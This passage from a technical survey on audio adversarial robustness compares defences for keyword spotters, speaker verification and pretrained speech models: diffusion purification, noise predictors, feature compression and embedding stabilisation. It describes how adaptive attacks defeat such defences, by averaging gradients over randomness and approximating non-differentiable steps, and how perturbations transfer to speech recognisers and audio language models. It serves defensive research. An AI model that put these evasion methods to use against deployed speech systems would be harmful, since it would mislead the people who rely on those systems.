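Wu and colleagues prove that adding more noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked recordings more alike. It also makes the distributions of different words more alike, so the amount of noise has to suit the attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under ten steps of PGD.

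| Limit per sample | 1 diffusion step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

The main comparison used three steps. The attacker knew the purifier and computed gradients through it. The other defence was a classifier trained on ten-step PGD examples with a limit of 0.002.

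| Attack | Adversarial training | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 100 | 97 |
| PGD, 100 steps, l-infinity | 71 | 84 |
| PGD, 100 steps, l2 | 65 | 84 |
| FAKEBOB (black-box) | 92 | 86 |

AudioPure did better against both white-box attacks and lost no accuracy when the norm changed, as expected of a method that doesn't train on a particular attack. Adversarial training did better on clean audio and against the black-box attack. It may also perform better than this baseline suggests, since Guimarães and colleagues reached over 90% on a harder 35-word task with TRADES and large pretrained networks, although their budget was slightly smaller.

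The test was fairly thorough. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps of PGD, and averaging the gradient over more noise samples made little difference. Still, the 84% accuracy is an upper bound, and both white-box attacks in the comparison were versions of PGD.

The purifier has to suit the audio. A diffusion model that cleaned spectrograms instead of waveforms had only 49% accuracy against the l2 attack. On a second dataset, with four keywords and only 100 test recordings, AudioPure lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 91% and had 61% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. A conventional denoiser trained on stored adversarial examples did far worse on the digits, with 1% accuracy under 70 steps of PGD and 41% after further training on attacks against the whole system.

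Unlike adversarial training, purification also slows every classification. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, classifying a one-second recording took 0.10 seconds without purification and 1.02 seconds with three purification steps.

### How much of the benefit comes from the noise

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AudioPure with and without its diffusion model. Speaker verification decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and its equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally likely. Their undefended system had an equal error rate of 1.25% on clean speech and 69.35% under a 50-step attack. One step of AudioPure reduced the rate under attack to 3.85%. Adding the noise without the diffusion model gave 4.05% and took less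 than a tenth of the time. At three steps, the noise alone gave 5.95%, compared with 7.00% for the full purifier.

They concluded that the noise gives most of the protection, and trained a network to produce better noise. For each recording, the network generates a pattern, mixes it with Gaussian noise and adds the result to the waveform. It is trained on pairs of clean and attacked recordings, with the attacks generated by running PGD against the verification system. Training favours noise that brings the embeddings of both recordings close to the embedding of the clean original, and leaves the verification system unchanged. The method therefore moves part of adversarial training into a separate module.

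The table gives equal error rates in per cent. The attacker can change each sample by at most about 0.0009. In the "unaware" column the attacker knows only the verification system, while in the "adaptive" column they also know the defence. The last column gives processing time as a fraction of the recording's length.

| Defence | Clean | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
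| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | 69.35 | – |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 0.006 |
| AudioPure, 1 step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 | 0.050 |
| Noise predictor, 1 step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 | 0.014 |
| Noise predictor, 2 steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 0.014 |
| Noise predictor, simple addition | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 | 0.014 |

The predictor's main advantages are speed and a lower error rate on clean speech. It also worked with three other verification systems without retraining, giving error rates of 0.7% to 2.9% under unaware attacks.

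The results against adaptive attacks complicate the claim about noise. Plain noise and AudioPure perform almost equally against an attacker who does not know the defence, but the error rate with plain noise is four times as high once the attacker knows it. Either the diffusion model adds real protection that the first experiment could not show, or it makes the gradient harder to follow, which would be a form of gradient masking that a stronger attack might overcome, closing the gap.

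The figure for plain noise is also odd. When Bai and colleagues removed the noise, the recordings made to defeat it gave an error rate of only 2.4%. A perturbation that works under fresh random noise should usually work without any, so the attack may have fitted a single noise draw that the test then reused. If so, a system that drew new noise each time would do better than 41.6%. A fairer test would average the attack's gradient over many draws and score the result on new ones.

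### What the remover knows about the attack

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, examined whether a system can recover the original recording from a perturbed one, and how much this depends on the information available to it. They perturbed LibriSpeech recordings with an iterative gradient attack, which computes a new perturbation for each recording, and with a trained network, which generates the perturbation in a single pass.

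The table shows the results for male speakers. The SNR is the ratio of the original speech to whatever difference remains after processing, so removing the perturbation should raise it. The equal error rate was 1.2% on the original recordings.

| Processing | Iterative attack: SNR | Iterative attack: error | Generator network: SNR | Generator network: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 dB | 56.7% | 32.4 dB | 18.6% |
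| Added Gaussian noise, 25 dB | 23.9 dB | 13.0% | 24.1 dB | 4.9% |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 31.3 dB | 56.6% | 32.4 dB | 18.1% |
| Same denoiser design, trained on the attack | 35.1 dB | 30.7% | 40.0 dB | 1.3% |
| Remover trained jointly with the generator | – | – | 50.3 dB | 1.2% |

A denoiser trained to remove ordinary noise at similar levels barely changed the adversarial perturbations. As with noise augmentation, training on random noise transferred poorly to attacks.

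Adding noise protected speaker verification against the iterative attack better than partial cleaning did. The denoiser trained on the attack brought the recordings about 4 dB closer to the originals and left an error rate of 31%, while added noise moved them 7 dB further from the originals and lowered the error rate to 13%. A perturbation depends on precise alignment with the network's gradient, and noise can apparently disrupt its effect without removing it. The perturbation that remains after partial cleaning may still point in a harmful direction.

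Perturbations from the generator network were much easier to remove. Unlike those from an iterative attack, they all came from a single network with fixed weights, so they probably share patterns that a denoiser can learn.

Only joint training restored the speech almost completely. When Chen and colleagues trained a generator first and a remover afterwards, the SNR reached only 36.4 dB, although the error rate still fell from 24.0% to 1.5%. Joint training rewarded the generator for perturbations that the remover could undo. This could suit voice privacy, where a speaker hides their identity from strangers and a trusted recipient recovers the original. A hostile attacker would instead optimise against the remover, a case they did not test.

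## Choosing and compressing the input features

Purification adds a processing step before an existing classifier, but most classifiers already process the waveform by computing a spectrogram. This step discards information, since a typical mel spectrogram has fewer than half as many values as the waveform. If a developer could choose features that leave out the details an attacker relies on, the classifier might become harder to fool with little extra computation.

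### What discarding detail can achieve

A front end that keeps only m of the n independent directions in which a waveform can vary removes most of the energy of random noise, which spreads evenly over all n. An attacker who knows the front end can put the whole perturbation into the m directions that remain, so the front end removes none of it. Backpropagation does this automatically, because the gradient is zero along every discarded direction. If the classifier computes a weighted sum of the front end's output, the attacker's perturbation still shifts that sum √n times as far as random noise of the same l2 norm, however small m is.

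Compression helps against an informed attacker only if it removes cues that the classifier would otherwise use and that a small perturbation can reverse. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, for example, the front end would have to keep the one strong cue and drop the many weak ones, which would also lower clean accuracy.

Tests with ordinary distortion reveal little about whether a choice of input features will withstand adversarial attacks. *LambdaMark* (2026), a paper on audio watermarks, notes that mel bands can average out a narrow high-frequency artefact that is strong in the full spectrum. *AWARE* (2025) compared a watermark detector with and without mel bands. After a neural vocoder had rebuilt the audio, the detector misread 1.6% of the watermark's bits with mel bands and 53% without them, which is no better than guessing. But the vocoder's distortion was not designed to fool the detector.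 *LCANets++* (2023) describes earlier networks with a sparse-coding front end, which represents each input with a few active elements. These networks coped with natural corruption but remained vulnerable to white-box attacks unless their developers knew the exact attack beforehand.

### Comparing spectrograms

A short-time Fourier spectrogram keeps the evenly spaced frequencies that a mel spectrogram merges into bands. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress the sound much further by expressing the logarithms of the mel bands as a sum of smooth curves and keeping only the first 13 to 40 terms, which capture the broad shape of the spectrum. A wavelet transform compares the sound with stretched and squeezed copies of one short wave.

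Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, compared these representations on environmental sounds. They extended the work in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), but the main results are the same, so the two papers amount to one experiment. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on ESC-50, its ten-class subset ESC-10 and UrbanSound8K, with several settings for each representation. Their six attacks included FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

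The table averages their results over the three datasets, using the most accurate setting for each representation. The fooling score summarises how well the six attacks worked and is 1 if they always succeed. The next column gives the number of gradient computations that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. The last column gives the share of attacks made against one network design that also fooled another design trained on the same representation.

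| Representation | Clean accuracy | Fooling score | Gradient computations | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 71.6% | 0.97 | 2,259 | 58% |
| Mel spectrogram | 86.3% | 0.96 | 2,696 | – |
| Short-time Fourier | 87.3% | 0.97 | 2,568 | 62% |
| Wavelet | 88.8% | 0.93 | 4,488 | 69% |

Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that more accurate classifiers were easier to attack. This holds when comparing different settings for the same representation. For each of the four representations on each of the three datasets, the most accurate setting also had the highest average fooling score. With MFCCs on ESC-10, for example, a sampling rate of 8 kHz gave 73.2% accuracy and a fooling score of 0.97, while 24 kHz gave 70.1% and 0.93.

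This pattern does not hold between representations. Classifiers using wavelets were the most accurate and had the lowest fooling score, while those using MFCCs were by far the least accurate and no harder to fool than those using the Fourier spectrogram. MFCCs discard the most detail, so this is also evidence against the idea that compression alone makes a classifier robust. The one advantage of MFCCs was that attacks transferred less well between networks.

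Accuracy may not be the cause even where the pattern holds. The best sampling rate for MFCCs was only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the next best. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain why the best rate's fooling score was 0.02 to 0.04 higher.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the attacks altered the spectrogram as an image, with no common limit on the change to the sound, and nearly all succeeded. Drawing the spectrograms with a different colour scale lowered the fooling scores to 0.61–0.88 and accuracy to 61–80%, so the image format mattered. Some of the alterations may also be lost when the spectrogram is converted back to a sound file. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) reports that tiny changes to a few frequency values can change the output of music-genre classifiers, but that these changes often vanish when the audio is stored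 as whole-number samples. A fairer comparison would attack the waveform through each front end with the same perturbation budget.

### A front end designed to resist attacks

The same team had earlier built a whole classifier around robust features. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, avoided neural networks for the final decision because they expected low-dimensional, hand-designed features to give an attacker less to work with. Their system processes a recording as follows:

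1. It computes a wavelet spectrogram with 256 frequency bins and draws it on three magnitude scales and in three colour schemes, which gives nine images.
2. A filter sharpens the fine detail in each image. Singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a weighted sum of simple patterns, then keeps the strongest half of the patterns.
3. A denoising autoencoder smooths the result. This is a small neural network trained to restore images from corrupted copies.
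4. A grid of 8 × 8 pixels slides over zones of different sizes. SURF, a method from image recognition, describes how brightness changes in each zone with 64 numbers.
5. A clustering algorithm, k-means++, has already grouped such descriptions from the training data. The centres of the groups form a codebook, and the system replaces each description with its distances to these centres.
6. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the label. It separates classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

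The table shows each classifier's clean accuracy on wavelet spectrograms, then the average share of attacked examples that fooled it, both in per cent. GoogLeNet and AlexNet are deep image networks.

| Classifier | Clean, ESC-10 | Clean, ESC-50 | Clean, UrbanSound8K | Fooled by attacks made for networks | Fooled by attacks made for SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 95 | 53 |
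| AlexNet | 82.9 | 66.4 | 90.1 | 94 | 55 |
| Linear SVM | 70.5 | 55.1 | 72.9 | 67 | 94 |
| Robust design | 79.1 | 60.4 | 86.4 | 51 | 62 |

On clean data from each dataset, the robust design was 4 to 11 points less accurate than the better network, but attacks made for networks fooled it about half as often as they fooled the networks. The attack results are not like for like, because Esmaeilpour and colleagues computed white-box attacks on the networks and then transferred the same examples to the robust design. Attacks made for SVMs fooled the robust design more often than they fooled the networks. One of the two SVM attacks corrupts the training labels and does not perturb recordings. The other, which perturbs the input, fooled the robust design about 60% of the time and the linear SVM 93%.

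The fooling rate also appears to include examples that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. On ESC-50, the robust design mislabelled 40% of clean recordings and 49% of those attacked through the networks, so the attacks added little error. On UrbanSound8K, they raised its error from 14% to 51%.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues removed one part of the image processing at a time to measure how much each contributed. Without the autoencoder, robustness fell by 6 points against attacks made for networks and by 9 against those made for SVMs. Removing the singular value decomposition lowered it by 4 and 6 points, respectively. Both removals also lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points, so these parts improved accuracy as well as robustness. Against network attacks, the effects of all the parts add up to only about 13 points, but the gap between the robust design and the networks is over 40.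 The rest must come from the later steps or from the attacks' failure to transfer.

#### Could an attack follow the gradient?

Nothing in the design seems to rule this out. The wavelet transform, sharpening filter and autoencoder all have usable derivatives, and the decomposition normally does too. SURF adds up local brightness differences and their absolute values, which change smoothly almost everywhere if the grid is fixed. Distances to the codebook's centres are also smooth, and the paper gives the gradient of the SVM's polynomial kernel.

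Some implementations include a discontinuous step, such as assigning each description to its nearest centre. An attacker could replace this step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did to get around gradient masking. The attacker could also train a neural network to imitate the whole system, then attack the imitation. Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe no attack through the complete pipeline, so their results do not show how robust the design is against an attacker who knows it.

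### Compressing the features of speech

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, ran the much stricter test that the 2019 design lacked. They compared 22 transformations: four that alter the waveform directly, three that remove frequencies, seven kinds of audio compression and eight versions of their method, Feature Compression (FeCo). They released their test platform as SpeakerGuard.

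FeCo works on the features of a recording, with one vector for each short window, or frame:

1. It decides how many frames to keep. With the usual 100 frames a second and a ratio of 0.2, a four-second recording goes from 400 frames to 80.
2. It picks 80 of the frames at random as starting centres and runs k-means clustering, which groups frames with similar features even if they are far apart in time.
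3. It replaces each group with its average and passes the 80 averages to the speaker recogniser.

Clustering frames and averaging each group suits speaker recognition, which depends less on the order of sounds than speech recognition does. Averaging five frames reduces independent errors by a factor of √5, or 7 dB, but it doesn't reduce a perturbation that shifts all five in the same direction. Such a perturbation is harder to design when the clustering starts from random centres, because the groups can differ each time the system processes the recording.

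The initial tests used an older statistical speaker recogniser (an i-vector system) with ten enrolled speakers and a limit of 0.002 per sample. The table shows percentage accuracy against attackers who did not know about the transformation.

| Transformation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, l2 | FAKEBOB (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 0 | 6.5 | 19.8 |
| White noise, 16 dB | 89.2 | 81.2 | 89.1 | 95.4 |
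| Rounding the samples | 86.8 | 67.2 | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| FeCo | 94.0 | 20.8 | 91.4 | 85.5 |
| AMR speech compression | 96.8 | 15.9 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4 | 0 | 87.6 | 71.1 |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6 | 0 | 87.4 | 32.0 |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9 | 0 | 84.6 | 54.3 |

All the transformations in the table undid most of the very quiet Carlini–Wagner perturbations, which were about 53 dB below the speech. PGD's perturbations, at 31 dB below the speech, survived MP3 compression and low-pass filtering completely, although the attacker had not tried to evade either. These perturbations must therefore lie partly in detail that the filter and the compression keep.

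#### Adaptive attacks without adversarial training

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each transformation. Using techniques from Athalye and colleagues, the attacker ignored rounding and compression when computing the gradient and, for random steps, averaged the gradient over many draws.

White-box adaptive attacks weakened rounding, smoothing, filtering, added noise and FeCo. They also broke variable-bit-rate MP3 and AAC compression, with a perturbation at most about 4 dB louder. Chen and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for FeCo. It repeats every frame so that FeCo's clustering should return the frames the attacker wants, but it worked less well than averaging the gradient, partly because FeCo returned the frames in an unpredictable order.

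Constant-bit-rate compression appeared to resist PGD, probably because it changes the signal too much for the attacker's approximation to give a useful gradient. The adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the perturbation, still succeeded often against constant-rate AAC and MP3, with perturbations about 33 and 35 dB below the speech. These had less energy than PGD's perturbations, though they may have exceeded PGD's limit at individual samples. Chen and colleagues say that breaking these defences would require a better approximation, so PGD's failure is weak evidence of robustness.

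### Combining compression with adversarial training

The i-vector system could not be trained adversarially, so Chen and colleagues switched to AudioNet, a neural network that identified 251 LibriSpeech speakers. They built each transformation into AudioNet and trained the network on ten-step PGD examples. The table shows percentage accuracy under adaptive attacks. For random transformations, these attacks averaged the gradient over 50 draws. Kenansville is a black-box attack that breaks speech into components and rebuilds it without some of them.

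| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 95.7 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 85.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, with downsampling | 95.3 | 51.4 | 44.1 | 79.9 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial, with median smoothing | 92.8 | 49.8 | 44.1 | 76.4 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, with rounding | 95.7 | 72.1 | 64.1 | 79.8 | 0.3 |
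| Adversarial, with added noise | 95.6 | 61.1 | 59.2 | 94.7 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial, with FeCo | 97.8 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 98.1 | 39.9 |

Downsampling and smoothing made the adversarially trained network less robust, so discarding detail does not always help. FeCo, however, raised its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by 32 points and recovered 2 of the 3 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

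One result suggests that the FeCo figures were too high. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the network with FeCo kept 96.0% accuracy, while the one with adversarial training alone fell to 0%. This attack has no fixed budget, so it was probably stopping too early or handling the randomness badly. When Chen and colleagues set the attack to produce more confident errors, it succeeded almost every time, but with a perturbation only 15.6 dB below the speech.

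They also strengthened PGD on 1,000 of the recordings. Averaging over 275 draws and using smaller steps lowered the accuracy of adversarial training with FeCo to 60.6%. Tuning the step size lowered the accuracy of adversarial training without FeCo to 47.0%. This shrank FeCo's advantage from 32 percentage points to 13.6. The attack needed 27,500 gradient computations per recording with FeCo and 100 without it. The extra computation slows the attack, but someone with a graphics card can easily run it on a single recording.

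#### Why FeCo helped

Chen and colleagues credit FeCo's randomness. During training, the network sees a differently compressed version of each recording every time, which works like data augmentation. This explanation fits the higher clean accuracy and Yang and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks generalise poorly from their training examples. Added noise is also random but helped much less. Chen and colleagues argue that FeCo varies more, because averaging over more random draws kept improving an attack until about 275 draws for FeCo, compared with 50 for noise.

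The network could also adapt to FeCo during training. The i-vector system was trained on uncompressed features, and FeCo was applied only at test time, where adaptive attacks defeated it. AudioNet was adversarially trained on compressed features, so it could learn to rely on cues that survive both the clustering and the perturbation. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm that explanation.

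Part of the remaining advantage may come from noisy gradients, which would be less favourable to FeCo. More averaging no longer helped PGD, but an attack with an adaptive step size or several restarts might still do better. Training with FeCo and then fixing the starting centres at test time would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy under attack stayed near 60%, the benefit would have to come from what the network learned, whereas a fall to 47% would point to the randomness at test time. Chen and colleagues did not include this comparison.

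### Recent tests of similar front ends

No one appears to have published a retest of FeCo or the 2019 wavelet design in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is on general audio compression, often for speech recognisers or language models that accept audio.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that EnCodec, a neural audio codec, stopped almost all attacks that were not designed to evade it. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) found that lossy compression weakened its attack on speech language models. Both papers warn that an attacker who knew about the compression could design around it. Neither result goes beyond what Chen and colleagues had already found for attackers unaware of the defence.

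Modern speech models often use a tokenizer, which turns sound into a sequence of entries from a learned codebook, much as the 2019 design compared its image features with cluster centres. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) presents an attack on such tokenizers that transfers between models, so a codebook is not a defence in itself. The paper also proposes a more robust tokenizer.

Newer attacks may not depend on fine detail. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* perturbs the features that a pretrained speech model computes and then synthesises a new waveform from them. In one set of tests on the speech recogniser Whisper-small, the error rate under this attack was 75% without a defence and between 57% and 79% with four kinds of input preprocessing. A front end that preserves the information a speech model uses will probably also preserve much of such a perturbation.

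## Making the embeddings of pretrained speech models stable

A developer can also defend the embedding itself. This is most attractive for large pretrained speech models, because many classifiers can share one model, and making its embeddings stable once might protect all of those classifiers. Mousavi and colleagues published a method for doing this in October 2026. Heinrich and colleagues had earlier trained bird-sound embeddings to resist attacks, but only for a single task.

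### How one model serves many classifiers

Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM learn from unlabelled speech, largely by predicting what belongs in masked stretches of a recording. Their Large versions have 24 layers and about 316 million parameters. To build a keyword spotter from one of them, a developer usually freezes its weights and trains a small classifier on its output. Another developer can use the same frozen model to recognise speakers.

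Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, describe SUPERB, a benchmark that tests frozen models in this way on 15 tasks. The classifier's input is a weighted average of the outputs of all the layers:

z = Σₗ αₗ · hₗ, with αₗ ≥ 0 and Σₗ αₗ = 1

Here hₗ is the output of layer l, and the weights αₗ are learned together with the classifier. One GPU is enough for this, whereas retraining all of Wav2Vec2 Large takes four to eight.

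Mixing the layers can greatly improve accuracy. With the smaller Wav2Vec2 Base, using the mixture instead of only the last layer raised accuracy from 46% to 75% for speaker identification and from 58% to 92% for intent recognition. When Yang, Chang and colleagues tested layers one at a time, the middle layers were best for identifying speakers and the higher ones for recognising the sounds of speech. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) reports that speakers were harder to tell apart in Wav2Vec2's late layers than in those of an untrained network. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) found phonetic and word information concentrated in different layers of different models. Nobody can therefore know in advance which layers a future task will rely on.

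### Why every classifier inherits the weakness

A perturbation that changes the shared model's output also changes the input of every classifier built on it. The weights of these models are public, so an attacker can compute such a perturbation without knowing what the classifier does.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues were the first to test this, in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021). Their attack weights all layers equally and pushes the resulting embedding as far as possible from its original value. It lowered performance on all nine tasks they tried. The table shows percentage accuracy for four classifiers built on Wav2Vec2. All four were 100% accurate on the unperturbed test recordings.

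| Task | Attack computed on Wav2Vec2 | Attack computed on HuBERT | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 65.7 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| Intent | 55.7 | 88.3 | 93.7 |
| Speaker | 81.3 | 87.7 | 97.7 |
| Emotion | 79.3 | 87.3 | 95.7 |

Perturbations that moved the embeddings further caused more speech-recognition errors. In a test with perturbations of similar loudness, the attack computed on Wav2Vec2 moved the embeddings by 81% of their length on average, and the recogniser got 19% of words wrong. The attack computed on HuBERT moved them by 58%, and the recogniser got 6% wrong. Gaussian noise moved them by 30%, but the recogniser got only 0.5% wrong, so the direction of the movement must matter as well as its size.

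These attacks do less damage than attacks designed for a specific task. When Mousavi and colleagues attacked complete systems at 30 dB, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on frozen models fell to between 0.5% and 7.5%.

Pretraining also helps attacks to transfer. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) computed perturbations, averaging 30 dB, to make two pretrained speech recognisers output a chosen sentence. They then ran the perturbed audio through twelve other recognisers. The six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook speech output 50% to 81% of the attacker's words. The two pretrained on other data output about 20%, and the four without this kind of pretraining output less than 8%.

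Retraining the shared model on new data does not reliably remove the weakness. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied private speech recognisers that developers had adapted from public models to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations computed on the public models, at 27 dB or quieter, raised the private recognisers' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* reports a similar result for CLAP, the encoder that matches sounds with text. Twenty passes of ordinary retraining lowered the success rate of a targeted attack only from 86.4% to 82.1%.

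### When a prediction must hold

The defence of Mousavi and colleagues rests on a simple condition. Let z be the embedding of a recording, r the change that a perturbation causes in it, and m the distance from z to the nearest decision boundary. The prediction cannot change if

‖r‖₂ < m

The proof for a linear classifier is short.

1. The classifier gives class k the score wₖ · z + bₖ. The true class y beats a rival class j when the gap g = (w_y − wⱼ) · z + b_y − bⱼ is positive.
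2. The boundary between the two classes is the flat surface where g = 0. The distance from z to that surface is g / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂.
3. The perturbation changes the gap by (w_y − wⱼ) · r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂ · ‖r‖₂ in size, so the distance to the boundary shrinks by at most ‖r‖₂.
4. If ‖r‖₂ is smaller than the distance to the nearest boundary, it is smaller than the distance to all of them. Every gap stays positive and y keeps the highest score.

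For example, a classifier might have two classes, "yes" and "no", and embeddings of only two numbers. The weights are (2, 1) for "yes" and (−1, −3) for "no", and the constants b are 0 and 1. A recording of "yes" has the embedding (1, 0.75). Its scores are 2.75 for "yes" and −2.25 for "no", a gap of 5. The difference between the weights is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the embedding's distance from the boundary is 5/5 = 1.

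An attack that moves the embedding by 0.9 straight towards the boundary reduces the gap to 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, so the answer is still "yes". A movement of 1.2 in the same direction makes the gap −1 and changes the answer to "no". But a movement of 1.2 parallel to the boundary, by (0.96, −0.72), leaves the gap at 5. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a prediction to hold. This would explain how Gaussian noise can move an embedding a long way and do little harm.

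The idea is older than its use in speech. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used a Lipschitz constant to limit how far the representation could move. This gives a guarantee, but the constant is difficult to compute for large networks. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proved essentially the same condition for linear classifiers on pretrained models and tested it on images. In one experiment, only 13% of test images met the condition, and all of them withstood the attack. In total, 42% of test images withstood it.

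Mousavi and colleagues measure movement by running attacks. An attack finds a large movement but not necessarily the largest possible one, so their measurements do not certify any prediction. They use the condition to design the training and to help explain its results.

### Training the shared model

The method has two stages, with ordinary training of the task classifier in between. The first stage changes the weights of the shared model before anyone has chosen a task, using 100 hours of unlabelled recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection.

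For each recording, ten steps of PGD at 30 dB look for the perturbation that most disturbs the layers. The disturbance of layer l is

dₗ = (1 / (T · D · σₗ²)) · Σₜ ‖hₗ,ₜ(x + δ) − hₗ,ₜ(x)‖₂²

where T is the number of time frames and D the number of values per frame. The constant σₗ is the typical size of the layer's values in the original model. Without it, layers with large values would dominate. Mousavi and colleagues fix σₗ before training, so the model cannot lower dₗ by making σₗ larger.

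The training combines the layers' disturbances into a smooth version of their maximum:

(1/β) · log[ (1/L) · Σₗ exp(β · dₗ) ]

L is the number of layers and β is 30. Suppose one of 24 layers has a disturbance of 0.5 and the others 0.1. That layer then receives more than 99.9% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 4% under a plain average. Once the disturbances have fallen to 0.02 and 0.01, it receives 5.5%. The training therefore concentrates on the most disturbed layers early on and later weights all layers almost equally.

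A second term keeps the model useful by penalising the distance between the new and original models' outputs for the clean recording, averaged over all layers and multiplied by 0.2. Without this term, the model could become stable by producing nearly the same output for every recording.

### Training the classifier and widening its margin

The developer of a particular task then freezes the new shared model and trains the layer weights αₗ and a linear classifier on labelled clean audio. This is the usual procedure and involves no attacks.

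The last stage moves the decision boundaries away from the training examples. The ordinary loss does not directly reward this. In the two-class example, multiplying all the weights and constants by ten raises the gap from 5 to 50 and lowers the loss, but the embedding is still at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Mousavi and colleagues therefore add a reward for the distance itself:

loss = L − λ · m_τ, where m_τ = −τ · log Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ / τ)

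L is the ordinary loss, mⱼ is the distance to the boundary with rival class j, and the sum covers every class except the true one. m_τ smoothly approximates the smallest of these distances and never exceeds it. λ is set to 2 and τ to 0.1.

Only the classifier's weights and constants change at this stage. The shared model and the layer weights stay fixed, so the program can compute the embeddings once and store them. It uses only clean recordings to train the classifier and choose the settings.

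The smooth stand-in is loose when there are many classes, because it can be lower than the true margin by up to τ · log(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. This is 0.11 for four emotions but 0.71 for the 1,251 speakers of VoxCeleb1, which is large given that the method scales embeddings to a typical length of about 1 or less. For speakers, the training may therefore push the boundaries away from many rival classes at once instead of concentrating on the nearest one. Averaged over the tasks, robust accuracy was still 2.5 points higher with the smooth stand-in than with the exact minimum.

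### Why stabilising the last layer is not enough

The method adapts an earlier one for images. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained the image encoder CLIP to minimise

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. This single term makes the final embedding stable and also keeps it close to the original. The retraining took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest. Its average score under attack rose from 2 to 33 at the smaller of two budgets, while its score on clean images fell from 76 to 71.

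This works for systems that use only the encoder's final output. Speech classifiers also use the earlier layers. If rₗ is the movement of layer l after averaging over time and scaling, the mixed embedding moves by

‖Σₗ αₗ · rₗ‖₂ ≤ Σₗ αₗ · ‖rₗ‖₂ ≤ maxₗ ‖rₗ‖₂ ≤ √(maxₗ dₗ)

The first step uses the triangle inequality. The second holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, and the third because averaging over frames cannot increase the typical movement. Limiting the movement of the layer that moves most therefore limits the movement of every mixture of layers a task might use. Limiting only the last layer's movement protects only tasks that use that layer alone.

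Suppose a speaker classifier averages the embeddings from layers 12 and 24 equally, and a recording's average lies 0.10 from the nearest decision boundary. After training on the last layer alone, a perturbation might still move layer 24's embedding by 0.02 and layer 12's by 0.40. The average can then move by 0.21, enough to change the classifier's answer. If both embeddings move by 0.08, the average moves by at most 0.08 and the answer stays the same.

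Later layers can learn to cancel a disturbance that earlier ones let through, so a stable last layer doesn't imply stable middle layers. On the intent task, Mousavi and colleagues found that last-layer training gave the smallest movement in the last layer of any version they tested, but the largest in most of the earlier layers.

### Results on three models and four tasks

They tested Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, all in the Large version, on the four tasks from their adversarial-training experiment. The perturbation budget was 30 dB, a level they took from Olivier and colleagues. A recording counted as robust only if its label survived all four attacks:

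- AutoPGD, which raises the ordinary classification loss.
- An attack that reduces the distance to the nearest decision boundary.
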